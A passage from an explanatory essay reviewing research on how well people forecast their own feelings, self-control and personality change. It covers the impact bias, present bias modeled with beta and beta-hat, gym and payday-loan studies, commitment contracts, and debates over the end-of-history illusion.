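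Much of the disagreement is therefore about which feeling matters. Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much events will change their general mood, and say their 2012 studies did not directly test forecasts of how long feelings last. There is reasonable evidence, though weaker than the 2012 paper suggested, that people are fairly good at predicting how they will feel about an event while they are thinking about it. They are worse at predicting how much of their lives it will affect, even if the wording of the question has made this error look larger than it is.

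### Being wrong and still knowing who will suffer more

All these comparisons use average error. In *The Accuracy or Inaccuracy of Affective Forecasts Depends on How Accuracy Is Indexed* (2012), Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling instead reanalyzed studies in which the same people forecast and later reported their feelings, and found that the correlation between the two averaged about 0.28. As with the nurses who forecast their homesickness, forecasts can be wrong on average even when people who predict stronger feelings tend to report stronger ones.

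A correlation of 0.28 is modest, however. If forecasts and feelings both follow bell curves, and we pick two people at random, the one who predicted feeling worse will feel worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Noise in the answers makes people look somewhat worse at forecasting than they are. If forecasts and reports each had a reliability of 0.75, the correlation without noise would be about 0.37, and the 59% would rise to 62%. The clinic in Gosling's example could therefore use its clients' forecasts to decide whom to prepare first, but it would often choose wrongly.

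People could probably rank themselves better if they paid more attention to their own temperament. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Neglect Who They Really Are When Predicting Their Own Future Happiness* describes a study by Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn, who asked a large sample of Belgians in October 2008 how they would feel the day after the US election. The researchers found that a cheerful or gloomy disposition may predict later happiness better than any particular event, but that most people leave it out of their forecasts.

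### Elections that keep having effects

Elections suit this research because their dates are known in advance and millions of people care about the result, but the findings have been inconsistent. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Emotions, Politics, and 2016 US Election* notes that overestimation of emotional impact is less clear in elections than elsewhere. According to PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results*, Trump supporters with strongly negative beliefs about Joe Biden did not fit the general pattern. Age may also matter. *Age differences in affective forecasting and experienced emotion* reports a survey of 762 American voters in 2008, of whom 346 answered again two days after the election. Older people made more accurate forecasts among the winner's supporters, but not among the loser's.

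*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) extends the question from feelings to enduring psychological traits. To predict both well, voters had to foresee changes that did not fade quickly. Stavrova (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, surveyed 623 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, seven times from three weeks before the election to sixteen weeks after it. When the results came in, Democrats' well-being, optimism, sense of control over their lives and trust in institutions fell. They also became more cynical, were more inclined to believe in conspiracies and reported more disrespect from other people. These changes lasted up to four months. Republicans changed in the opposite direction.

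A typical Democrat who had expected to be back to normal by February would have been wrong. People can still overestimate a change that is real and lasting, so this finding is consistent with the impact bias. But it limits how far the Texas result applies to other elections. Stavrova also cites earlier studies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom that found no significant change in well-being after national elections.

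One reason for the difference may be that an election continues to affect people after the result. Focalism leads to overestimates because other things soon take up people's attention. After the 2024 election, many of those other things were consequences of the result, and the last survey came a month after the new president took office. Personal events also vary in this way. A lost football game has few consequences a few days later, whereas a divorce may bring a custody hearing, a smaller flat and a difficult Christmas. Someone who expects to feel bad for a long time after a divorce may be right even if she pictures only the day her husband leaves.

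Voters may also find it hard to learn from their mistakes, because they misremember what they predicted. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (Boeltzig, 2026) describes a survey of American voters a week before the 2024 election and again a week after it. In the second survey, Kamala Harris's voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they had, while Trump's voters remembered predicting a fairer one. Harris's voters also overestimated how optimistic they had been. These predictions were mostly about the election, not feelings, but if people misremember predictions of their feelings in the same way, they will learn little from even repeated experience.

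### When a wrong forecast leads to a wrong want

People often want things because of how they expect to feel, so an impact bias can make them want the wrong things, depending on what they compare.

Someone who exaggerates the effect of every option in the same proportion will still rank them correctly. Suppose a graduate expects one job to raise her happiness by 4 points and another by 2, but the true effects are half as large. She rightly prefers the first job, but she thinks its advantage is 2 points when it is really 1. This can mislead her when she weighs the job against something she predicts accurately. If the first job requires a long commute that she correctly expects to lower her happiness by 1.5 points, she might still take it and be worse off than in the second job.

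Buyers are often right that a purchase will make them happier but overestimate by how much. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years' time with the satisfaction they later reported. Moving into a home they had bought was associated with higher satisfaction, but the long-term gain was smaller than buyers had expected. Some of them may therefore have paid too much or taken on too much debt. Wilson and Gilbert similarly note that someone who buys a new car might have got more pleasure from spending the money on something else.

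People can make larger mistakes when they exaggerate their feelings about some outcomes more than others. Many people turn down a 50-50 bet unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, found that losses outweighed gains more in people's forecasts than in their experience, because people underestimated how readily they would rationalize a loss. Suppose a gambler expects a win to feel like +3 and a loss like −4. The average is −0.5, so she refuses the bet. If the win would really feel like +1.5 and the loss like −1, the average is +0.25 and, as far as her feelings go, she should have accepted. If she had exaggerated both by the same factor, refusing would have been correct.

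In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people who had voted in the 2020 US election said they had relied more on how intensely they expected to feel about the result than on how often or how long they would feel that way. If their self-reports are accurate, they were using the aspect of their feelings that people seem to predict best. Intensity may be most of what matters for a short experience such as a concert or a visit to the dentist, but it can mislead people badly when they choose a job or a house, because they will spend most of their time there thinking about something else.

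A wrong forecast may also have no effect on a preference. The Harvard students who hoped for a particular house were wrong about how much happier it would make them, but the lottery decided where they lived. Their mistake would have hurt them only if they had paid or given something up to get the house they wanted. An assistant professor may want tenure because it will let her spend ten years on a problem that nobody else thinks is worthwhile. She is probably wrong if she also expects tenure to make her happy for years, but she would want it just as much if she knew that.

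## Forecasting one's own self-control

The nurse who plans to save a fifth of her island pay is predicting what she will do. Saving means giving something up on payday for a benefit years away. Many people willingly plan to make that trade but refuse when the day comes. Economists explain this by present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate drawbacks and benefits over all later ones. How strong people's present bias is and how well they foresee it are separate questions.

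### The β-δ model

Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces the standard model to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). A person values a stream of present and future utilities, u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and shrinks a benefit a little more for each period of waiting. The factor β applies only once, to everything that comes after now. If β is 1, a person's ranking of two future benefits stays the same as they get closer, but if β is below 1, it can flip when the earlier one becomes available.

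Suppose δ is 1 and β is 0.6 for a woman deciding whether to go to the gym. Before discounting, the effort of a visit counts as 10 and the later health benefit as 14. On Sunday, both the effort and the benefit of a Monday visit lie in the future, so she values the visit at 0.6 × (14 − 10), or 2.4, and wants to go. On Monday, the effort counts in full, but the benefit counts for only 0.6 × 14, or 8.4. Since 8.4 is less than 10, she stays home.

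What she predicts on Sunday depends on a third number, β̂, which is the β she believes she will have on Monday. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin introduced it. A naive person has a β̂ of 1, so she expects no present bias. A sophisticated person has a β̂ equal to her β, so she expects exactly the bias she will have. A partly naive person has a β̂ between her β and 1. In the example, she predicts that she will go to the gym if 14 × β̂ is more than 10, which requires a β̂ above about 0.714. The naive person therefore expects to go on Monday, and the sophisticated one expects to stay home. Someone with a β̂ of 0.7 is partly naive but still predicts correctly, because her error is too small to change her prediction.

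Naivete differs from projection bias, which is a mistake about future tastes. A naive person may know exactly how unpleasant a treadmill workout will be and how glad she will be afterwards that she did it. She only underestimates how much the unpleasantness will affect her decision when it is time to exercise.

### When self-knowledge helps and when it hurts

Naive people are especially prone to putting things off. Suppose a woman has a tax form that takes 10 units of effort to fill in, and each day of delay adds the equivalent of 1 unit to a bill she will pay next year. Her present bias is mild, with a β of 0.9. Doing the form today feels like 10 units, while doing it tomorrow feels like 0.9 × 11, or 9.9, so she would rather wait. If she is naive, she is sure she will do it tomorrow, but tomorrow she makes the same calculation, and she may never do it. A sophisticated person with the same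 β knows that she can't count on doing it tomorrow. A two-day delay feels like 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, which is more than 10, so she will put the form off for one day at most.

Self-knowledge can also make people give in sooner. Suppose someone owns a bottle of wine that would give her 10 in pleasure this year, 14 next year or 20 the year after, and she weights all future pleasure by β = 0.6. If she is naive, she expects to hold out for the 20, which seems worth 12 now, so she waits. Next year she will drink the wine, because 14 is more than the 12 she would still see in waiting. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would drink it next year. That 14 seems worth only 8.4 now, so she drinks the wine this year and gets 10, which is less than she would have got if she had been naive.

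O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), prove a general version of this contrast. A small present bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. There is some evidence for the result on immediate costs. Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues (2024), in *Sophistication about self-control*, classified people by comparing their ideal weight, their expected weight and their actual weight a year later. They found that sophistication fully made up for the disadvantages of limited self-control in investments with immediate costs and later benefits. The classification is rough, though, because someone who expects to miss her ideal weight may not care much about reaching it.

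A sophisticated person can also commit herself in advance. In the gym example she falls short by 1.6 on Monday, so an immediate penalty of 2 for staying home would get her to go, and she would gladly accept it on Sunday. The naive person sees no reason to sign up for a penalty. The partly naive person with a β̂ of 0.7 may do worse than either. She expects to fall short by only 0.2, so she accepts a penalty of 1, thinking it will be enough, but on Monday she stays home and incurs the penalty.

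### Forecasts of gym visits

Present bias is hard to measure from ordinary choices. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), choice data can give a precise estimate of the product βδ but much less precise estimates of β and δ separately, even if researchers assume that everyone is sophisticated. Asking people what they expect to do and then watching what they do helps researchers measure β̂ as well.

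Gyms are useful for studying how people forecast their own self-control because members' card swipes record their attendance. In the best-known study, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) found that people who seldom went chose memberships that cost them more than the alternatives. That choice alone does not show naivete, because someone who knows she has a self-control problem might choose a flat monthly fee so that free visits encourage her to go. Acland and Levy (2014) point out in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* that DellaVigna and Malmendier based their case for naivete on how members put off canceling.

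Acland and Levy directly asked students and staff at Berkeley who did not regularly use a gym to forecast their attendance. The final analysis included 111 people, about half of whom could earn $100 by going twice a week for a month. Everyone predicted how often they would go in later weeks, once before that month and once after it. The first predictions were 2.5 to 5.5 times too high, and the second were 2 to 4 times too high. An earlier version of the paper estimates that people foresaw about a third of their present bias. For example, someone whose β was 0.7, where 1 means no present bias, would have believed it was 0.9.

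Part of that error may have had nothing to do with self-control. Predictions fell by about three-quarters of a visit a week between the two sessions, even when Acland and Levy compared predictions made equally far ahead. They suggest that people may have started the semester too optimistic about their free time.

The study also tried to separate naivete from projection bias. People who had earned the $100 seemed to go to the gym more often afterwards, by about 0.2 visits a week, which Acland and Levy interpreted as a habit that people had failed to predict. But *Comment on "Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance"* (März, 2019) showed that the two had misreported the estimates behind this result, and the correct ones do not confirm that a habit formed. This removes the study's evidence for projection bias, since people may have been right not to expect a habit. The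 evidence for naivete remains, because people's overestimates of their attendance don't depend on the habit.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, ran a larger experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They distinguish how often people want to go, how often they expect to go and how often they do go. A sophisticated person with present bias goes as often as they expect to but less often than they want to, while for a partly naive person all three differ.

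To measure them, the researchers asked members to forecast their visits over the next four weeks with no payment and with payments of up to $12 a visit. They also asked how much each payment scheme was worth to them, then assigned payments at random and counted visits. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at $10, she is willing to give up $2 for the added incentive to go, which means she expects to go less than she would like. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. They knew they had a self-control problem but still overestimated how often they would go, although those who predicted more visits tended to make more. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂ of 0.84.

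### Unpleasant tasks and payday loans

Laboratory tasks give researchers more control over how much effort the work takes and when people do it. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose over seven weeks how much tedious transcription to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives a β of 0.83. Their predictions of their future choices about immediate work showed little sign that they expected this drop, with estimates of β̂ from 1.00 to 1.01. *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2025) estimated a β of 0.82 and a β̂ of 1.03 in a similar experiment.

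Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, question both studies' assumption that people are equally biased about work and money. People can save a payment or borrow against it, so they need not enjoy it on the day it arrives, but they experience the tedium of typing while they do it. In a three-day online experiment, the researchers varied separately whether the work and the pay were immediate. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted that they would choose 10% fewer. On average, they showed almost no present bias about money.

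The table compares the estimates for effort. The last column gives the share of their present bias that people foresaw, (1 − β̂) ÷ (1 − β).

| | β | β̂ | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, seven weeks | 0.83 | 1.00–1.01 | None |
| Fedyk's repetitive task | 0.82 | 1.03 | None |
| Transcription, three days | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | About 60% |
| Gym visits, four weeks | 0.55 | 0.84 | About 36% |

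The three-day result is less certain than the table suggests. The analysis included only 80 people, and when the researchers allow for different biases about work and money, their estimate of β̂ is not statistically distinguishable from either full naivete or full sophistication. A simpler comparison of average choices and predictions does favor partial awareness. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that their participants may have done better than those in earlier studies because they were predicting one day ahead rather than at least a week ahead.

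Paying for accurate predictions can distort these experiments, because someone who has predicted ten tasks can earn the bonus by doing ten. Cerrone and colleagues kept the bonus to 20 pence for this reason, and Carrera and colleagues paid nothing for accuracy.

Some people predict their own lapses well. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, studied customers of a large American payday lender, which makes small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. The sample was 1,205 borrowers at 41 branches in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the other three-quarters predicted correctly on average. These results differed sharply from what 103 experts on payday lending and behavioral economics had expected.

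Many of these accurate borrowers apparently foresaw that they would borrow again and wished they wouldn't. Allcott and colleagues also offered a reward for staying out of debt, and borrowers valued it at significantly more than standard theory would imply for someone with no self-control problem. Even someone who foresees borrowing again may have few ways to avoid it when short of money on payday.

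### Commitment contracts as evidence of sophistication

In the model, only someone who expects to misbehave has a reason to restrict her future choices. Economists have therefore often treated demand for commitment devices, such as locked savings accounts or self-imposed fines, as evidence of sophistication. Carrera and colleagues tested this on the same gym members.

Gym members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only apparent advantage is the pressure it creates to go. Even so, 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. On the usual interpretation, this would show that around half of the members were sophisticated, meaning aware of their own self-control problems.

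The researchers then offered $80 on condition that people went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. People who accepted a contract to go more were also more likely to accept one to go less, and about half of them did. Some people might really want to spend less time at the gym, but a desire for self-control can't easily explain both choices. People who expected to go far more often than a contract required were almost as likely to take it as those who expected to fall short, so the takers weren't mainly people for whom the condition was irrelevant. Carrera and colleagues also ruled out simple confusion between the two kinds of contract. They conclude that many people misjudge what such an offer is worth to them.

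Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they told some members how often they had gone in the past, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits. This made the members more aware of their bias, lowering the average β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78, closer to the truth, but it also reduced demand for contracts to go more. That makes sense if the contract may not work. A member who thinks she has a 90% chance of reaching 12 visits expects the condition to cost her $8 on average. If she learns that her chance is nearer 50%, the expected cost rises to about $40.

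The contracts changed behavior. Members randomly given the $80 incentive for 12 visits went about 3.5 more times. But the researchers' model implies that the people who chose the contracts were worse off on average, by the equivalent of about $8 to $19 each. Some missed the target and lost the money, while others went too little at the start and crammed in visits at the end.

Partly naive people may be especially likely to sign contracts that are too weak for them, as the person who set herself a penalty of 1 did. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income savers designed their own installment plan and chose their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

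Refusing a commitment is equally hard to interpret. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that even borrowers who don't choose to repay in regular installments would benefit from doing so, as one would expect if they were naive about their present bias. But borrowers' measured present bias did not predict whether they chose installments or explain who would benefit from them. This is a weak test of naivete, because the survey measured present bias with hypothetical choices between sums of money, where Cerrone and colleagues found hardly any bias.

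Demand for commitment therefore shows little by itself about how well someone predicts her own behavior. Comparing her forecasts with what she later does provides better evidence.

### Learning from failure

Allcott and colleagues' comparison of more and less experienced payday borrowers suggests that people can learn to predict their own borrowing. Someone who has renewed the same loan five times has had a bill and a due date to remind her each time. But the two groups may have differed from the start. Perhaps people who borrow often always expected to, while more optimistic people stopped after a few loans.

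Gym members also have plenty of experience, yet they remain too optimistic about how often they will go. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, offer biased memory as an explanation, using data from the same gym experiment. They asked members how many of the past 100 days they had gone to the gym and compared the answers with card records. Members had gone on about 23% of days but overestimated this by nine percentage points. They overestimated their future attendance by 15 points, or about four visits over four weeks. They were also at least 19 points more likely to remember a day when they had gone than a day when they hadn't.

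A person who wrongly remembers meeting her forecast can fall short repeatedly without noticing. If she forecasts nine visits a month, makes six and remembers nine, she has no reason to change her forecast.

Members who overestimated their past attendance more also overestimated their future attendance more. Sial and colleagues split members into two halves by how much they overestimated their past visits. The two halves were equally present-biased, but the half that overestimated more foresaw about 25% of their present bias, compared with about 50% for the other half. Those who overestimated more were also more likely to sign contracts to go more often, another sign that wanting a commitment contract does not show that people foresee their present bias.

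This correlation does not show that bad memory causes naivete. Someone who believes she is a regular gym-goer may fill the gaps in her memory with visits that fit that belief. Carrera and colleagues' experiment also gives a reason to think memory is only part of the problem. In the first wave, telling members how often they had actually gone barely changed their expectations. Only the later version, which added that members generally overestimate, significantly reduced those expectations. People can apparently see an accurate record of their past and still expect the next month to be different.

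### Predicting other people's self-control

People seem to be more realistic about others' self-control than about their own. In a 2016 draft of her paper, Fedyk describes a survey of 57 accounting students in San Francisco on the first day of class. They had until April 2 to choose a company to analyze and email their choice to their instructor. No two students could have the same company, so they had good reason to be quick. Some predicted when they would send the email, some predicted when their classmates would send it on average, and some predicted both.

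| | Average days before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Prediction for oneself | 22 |
| Prediction for classmates | 9 |
| Actual | 7 |

About a quarter of the students sent the email after the deadline. The gap between the two predictions was similar whether the same students answered both questions or different students answered each one.

Students' own predictions may have been wrong for reasons other than present bias, such as not knowing how busy they would be. Fedyk's later online experiment used repeated choices about tedious work to estimate present bias itself, measured by β, where 1 means no present bias. Participants believed that other people's β was 0.87, close to the actual 0.82, but that their own was 1.03. They therefore foresaw about 70% of other people's present bias and none of their own. In the 2016 draft's laboratory experiment, people chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when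 they had to do it immediately, but expected others to choose only about 1.4 fewer. They were more realistic about others than about themselves, but still underestimated others' present bias.

Fedyk found that the gap was larger among people who were more optimistic about their own enjoyment of the task and available time than about other people's. People may therefore believe general lessons about procrastination and still expect their own circumstances to be an exception.

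These studies asked people to predict a group's average, which is easier than predicting what one person will do. A student who knows that her classmates will typically send the email a week before the deadline may have no idea which of them will be late. She could still improve her forecast about herself by assuming that she will be about as slow as everyone else.

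## Forecasting change in one's personality, values and tastes

When the nurse decides whether to sign, she assumes that at forty she will still love adventure and make friends easily. Many psychologists think people in her position underestimate how much they will change. To test that, researchers need to measure how much adults change, most directly by asking the same people again years later.

### How much adults change

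Personality is fairly stable over ten years but much less so over a lifetime. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) estimates from small early studies that trait scores correlate at about 0.96 with scores a year later, which implies a correlation of about 0.65 after ten years. At that level, the more sociable of two randomly chosen people has about a 73% chance of still being the more sociable one ten years later. If change continued at the same rate, the correlation would fall below 0.1 after sixty years, although the rate may not be constant. Scientific American's *A Long-Running Study Finds People's Characters Don't Remain Fixed* describes a follow-up of Scots whom researchers had first studied in adolescence. By age 77, their traits related to dependability had changed substantially.

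These correlations mostly measure whether people keep their rank relative to one another, but a whole generation can also change in the same direction. According to Bleidorn and colleagues (2021), adults' traits tend to mature, though people differ in how fast, when and in which direction they change. The nurse can therefore expect to become somewhat more conscientious, but she may be an exception.

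Tastes change too. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* reports that over 13 years, people came to care more about a partner's status, resources, warmth and trustworthiness, and less about vitality and attractiveness.

People seem to underestimate how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and compared their answers with eight panel studies covering 166,971 people. The respondents thought personality traits changed significantly less than characteristics such as health and well-being. In the panels, traits changed about as much as many other characteristics, and more than life satisfaction, self-esteem, self-rated health and church attendance.

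The survey asked about people in general, so it doesn't show what anyone expects for themselves. The panel results are also averages, and Aaron Peikert, a reviewer of the paper, objected that these can hide changes in individuals. Wright and colleagues replied that they had asked the public about average change, so averages were the right comparison. But their ranking doesn't show that an individual's personality changes more than her life satisfaction, because rises and falls in satisfaction may cancel out across people. Wright and colleagues also adjusted for noise in the questionnaires and found the same mismatch between belief and data.

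### Predictors and reporters

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) named the illusion in *The End of History Illusion*. They argued that people of every age believe they have changed a lot but will remain the person they are now. More than 19,000 people took part, most of them recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness.

The researchers did not follow anyone over time. In the first study, everyone filled in a short questionnaire about their current personality. The researchers then randomly assigned people to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier ("reporters") or as they expected to ten years later ("predictors"). They measured change as the size of the difference between the two sets of answers, ignoring its direction.

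They then compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older. For example, they compared how much 18-year-olds expected to change by 28 with how much 28-year-olds said they had changed since 18. People change less as they get older, so a 30-year-old who expects to change less in her thirties than she did in her twenties may be right. A fair test therefore has to compare predictions and memories of the same decade of life. The comparison still involves people from different generations, and someone who was 18 in 2001 may have lived through a more or less eventful decade than someone who was 18 in 2011.

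The researchers used the same approach for values, tastes and concert tickets. The last column of the table gives the standardized gap between the two groups.

| | People | What they answered questions about | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | Five traits | 0.14 |
| Values | 2,717 | The importance of Schwartz's ten values | 0.46 |
| Tastes | 7,130 | Favorite music, food, hobby and type of vacation, and best friend | 0.19 |
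| Concerts | 170 | The price they would pay for a ticket | 0.16 |

In the first three studies, predictors expected less change than reporters remembered. Whether people were looking forward or back accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers about personality and 21% for values, a rough estimate made by squaring the gap. The gap in personality was similar at all ages. The gaps in values and tastes were smaller among older people but still present among those over 50.

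The large gap for values should be interpreted cautiously. Schwartz's theory focuses on how a person ranks her values against one another. Someone who now rates all ten values one point higher than she thinks she once did would count as having changed on every one, even though her priorities are the same.

Reporters and predictors may have understood words like "agreeable" differently, which could explain the gap in personality. The researchers therefore asked another 613 people to do both tasks, so that each person's reading of the words would affect both sets of answers, but the gap remained.

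### Can people remember how much they changed?

When people predict less change than others remember, the predictors could be expecting too little change, or the people looking back could be remembering more than occurred. Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers should have asked people for predictions and then followed the same people over time.

People's memories of how they have changed are a poor substitute for measuring the change. In the 13-year study of partner preferences, people had come to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* also notes that how people think their values have changed can differ substantially from how they actually changed.

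The clearest example comes from Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that questioned the same adults three times, about nine years apart. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, analyzed the answers of 2,390 people who had rated their lives from 0 to 10. In the second survey, people remembered being 0.53 points less satisfied ten years earlier, but their ratings had risen by only 0.07 points since the first survey.

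Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated the objection and used MIDUS to check their reporters' memories. They compared intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores agree. The correlation is 1 if everyone's two scores are identical, and it falls when people's rank order changes or when the whole group's scores shift.

| Personality scores compared | Intraclass correlation |
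|---|---|
| Two MIDUS surveys, about nine years apart | 0.52 |
| Present and remembered | 0.51 |
| Present and predicted | 0.65 |

Reporters remembered about as much change as MIDUS measured, while predictors expected less. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that errors of prediction caused at least part of the gap. But MIDUS used a different personality questionnaire and a different sample. The remembered and measured amounts could also match even if individual reporters remembered the wrong changes.

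The study of tastes was another attempt to deal with faulty memory. People may forget how conscientious they were ten years ago, but they probably remember who their best friend was. When they report having had a different best friend, it's hard to believe that they are generally misremembering.

### Expecting change without knowing which change

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which applies even if people's memories are perfect. Someone who expects to change but can't say in which direction may give her present answer as her best guess, like Carla, one of the four nurses who forecast their preferences.

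Let c be someone's present score and p her unknown future score. The first study inferred expected change from |E(p) − c|, the distance between her present score and her average expectation. But the change she should expect is E|p − c|, the average distance between her present score and her possible future scores. This is never smaller than |E(p) − c|, and it is larger whenever she thinks her score could either rise or fall. Comparing one group's best guesses with another group's remembered changes can therefore produce a gap even if nobody has made a mistake.

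The objection is especially serious for the study of tastes. Suppose everyone has a 40% chance of changing each of the five favorites over ten years, and knows it. A predictor would answer "the same" to all five questions, because that is the more likely outcome for each. Yet she would expect two of her answers to be wrong and would see a 92% chance of at least one change. Ten years later, the average reporter would correctly remember two changes. As Big Think explains, a person can consistently answer "no" to each specific change and "yes" to change in general.

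A detail in the supplement to the 2013 paper fits this explanation. People answered the taste questions on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt, but Quoidbach and colleagues reduced the answers to "same" or "different" for clarity. With the full scale, the gap was 0.06 instead of 0.19, though still statistically significant. Psychological Statistics' *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) also reports that readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalyzed some of the raw data and found that the illusion largely disappeared.

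The researchers had partly addressed this problem in another follow-up. They asked 1,163 people either how much they had "changed as a person" in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. Nobody had to name a direction, so a person who expected to change in some unknown way could say so, which answers Ellenberg's objection. People still expected less change than others remembered. But people remember how much they have changed much less clearly than they remember the name of a best friend, so Jarrett's objection applies more strongly to this follow-up.

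### Paying for a concert in ten years

The concert study tested whether expecting too little change could cost people money. Some participants named their favorite band and said how much they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named the band that had been their favorite ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, compared with $80 for the second.

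Ellenberg's objection is weaker here because people can more easily foresee the direction of change. A current favorite already ranks first, so its rank can only stay the same or fall. People who expect their musical tastes to change should therefore expect to want the ticket less.

The two groups still differed in what they knew. As Jarrett points out, people judging an old favorite band may have disliked its later albums or already seen it in concert several times. People judging a current favorite might reasonably hope that its best work is still to come, so if they were wrong, it could have been about the band's future instead of their own tastes. The prices were also hypothetical, and only 170 people took part. A better test would ask people to price a future concert and then ask them again when the date came.

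### Did Americans foresee how satisfied they would be?

The MIDUS survey allows a more direct test because participants predicted how they would rate their lives in ten years, then gave their actual ratings about nine years later. Harris and Busseri compared how much each person expected their rating to change with how much it did.

| Amount of change expected | Share of people |
|---|---|
| About right | 37.7% |
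| Too little | 35.9% |
| Too much | 26.4% |

The researchers concluded that the illusion did not describe most people, since almost two-thirds had expected the right amount of change or too much. Still, more people had expected too little change than too much.

Quoidbach and colleagues reanalyzed the survey in 2020 and reached the opposite conclusion. In data from 3,909 people, they found that satisfaction changed, whether up or down, by an average of about 0.15 points more than people had expected. The difference was clearest among people between their early forties and early seventies.

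Busseri and Harris (2020) reproduced this result in a smaller sample in their reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*. People had expected an average absolute change of 0.82 points, and the actual figure was 0.97. But when Busseri and Harris took the direction of change into account, people's forecasts were too optimistic by 0.26 points. People in their thirties, forties and fifties were too optimistic, those in their sixties were about right, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

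The two results are compatible. Suppose two people expect to rise by half a point, but one rises by two points and the other falls by two. On average, they have underestimated how much they would change and overestimated how much they would improve. The first error would matter to someone studying whether people think they have finished changing, while the second would matter more to someone deciding whether to give up a pension for a more enjoyable job.

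Harris and Busseri's table of correlations contains what may be the most useful result for judging self-forecasts, though neither side discusses it. People's forecasts correlated with their later satisfaction at 0.36, while ratings of their satisfaction when they made the forecast correlated with it at 0.52. Even the ratings they had given nine years before the forecast correlated with it more strongly, at 0.45. Those current ratings would therefore have been a better guide than the forecasts to who would be most satisfied in the third survey.

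Age explains some of this. Older people forecast lower satisfaction than younger people did, but later reported slightly higher satisfaction. These people's expectations of change made their forecasts less accurate at predicting who would be satisfied than the persistence baseline, which uses each person's current answer as the forecast.

### Students who expected to improve

Molouki and colleagues ran two smaller studies in which the same people predicted, experienced and remembered change. One followed 155 American college students for a year, and the other followed 203 graduating students for four months, from May to September. Both measured personality and the importance of Schwartz's values, and the second also included a general-knowledge quiz.

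Across these measures, absolute change exceeded people's predictions by an average of 0.72 standard deviations and the change they later remembered by 0.51. People predicted less change than they remembered, as in the 2013 studies, but only by 0.18. If those figures are right, comparing predictions with memories understates the error in predictions, because people also remember too little change.

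However, the students expected to improve, and on average they expected more improvement than occurred. The table shows the one-year study's personality results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted increases in the five traits as improvements because a separate group had generally rated such increases as desirable.

| | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 78 students who declined | +3.6 | −12.3 |
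| 77 students who improved | +7.7 | +13.1 |
| All students | +5.7 | +0.3 |

The students who declined were wrong by about 16 points on average, and those who improved were wrong by about 5. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people underestimate change mainly because they fail to foresee decline.

The table fits that conclusion, but general optimism and an inability to foresee the direction of change are enough to produce the pattern, without a particular inability to foresee decline. If all 155 students had predicted a rise of 5.7 points, the errors would have been about 18 points for those who declined and 7 for those who improved. The students' actual predictions were slightly better than this, since those who improved had predicted larger gains.

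For the nurse, this is a different warning from the 2013 paper's. She may readily believe that she will become wiser, calmer and better organized on the island, but not that she might become lonelier or less curious.

### How much of the change is noise?

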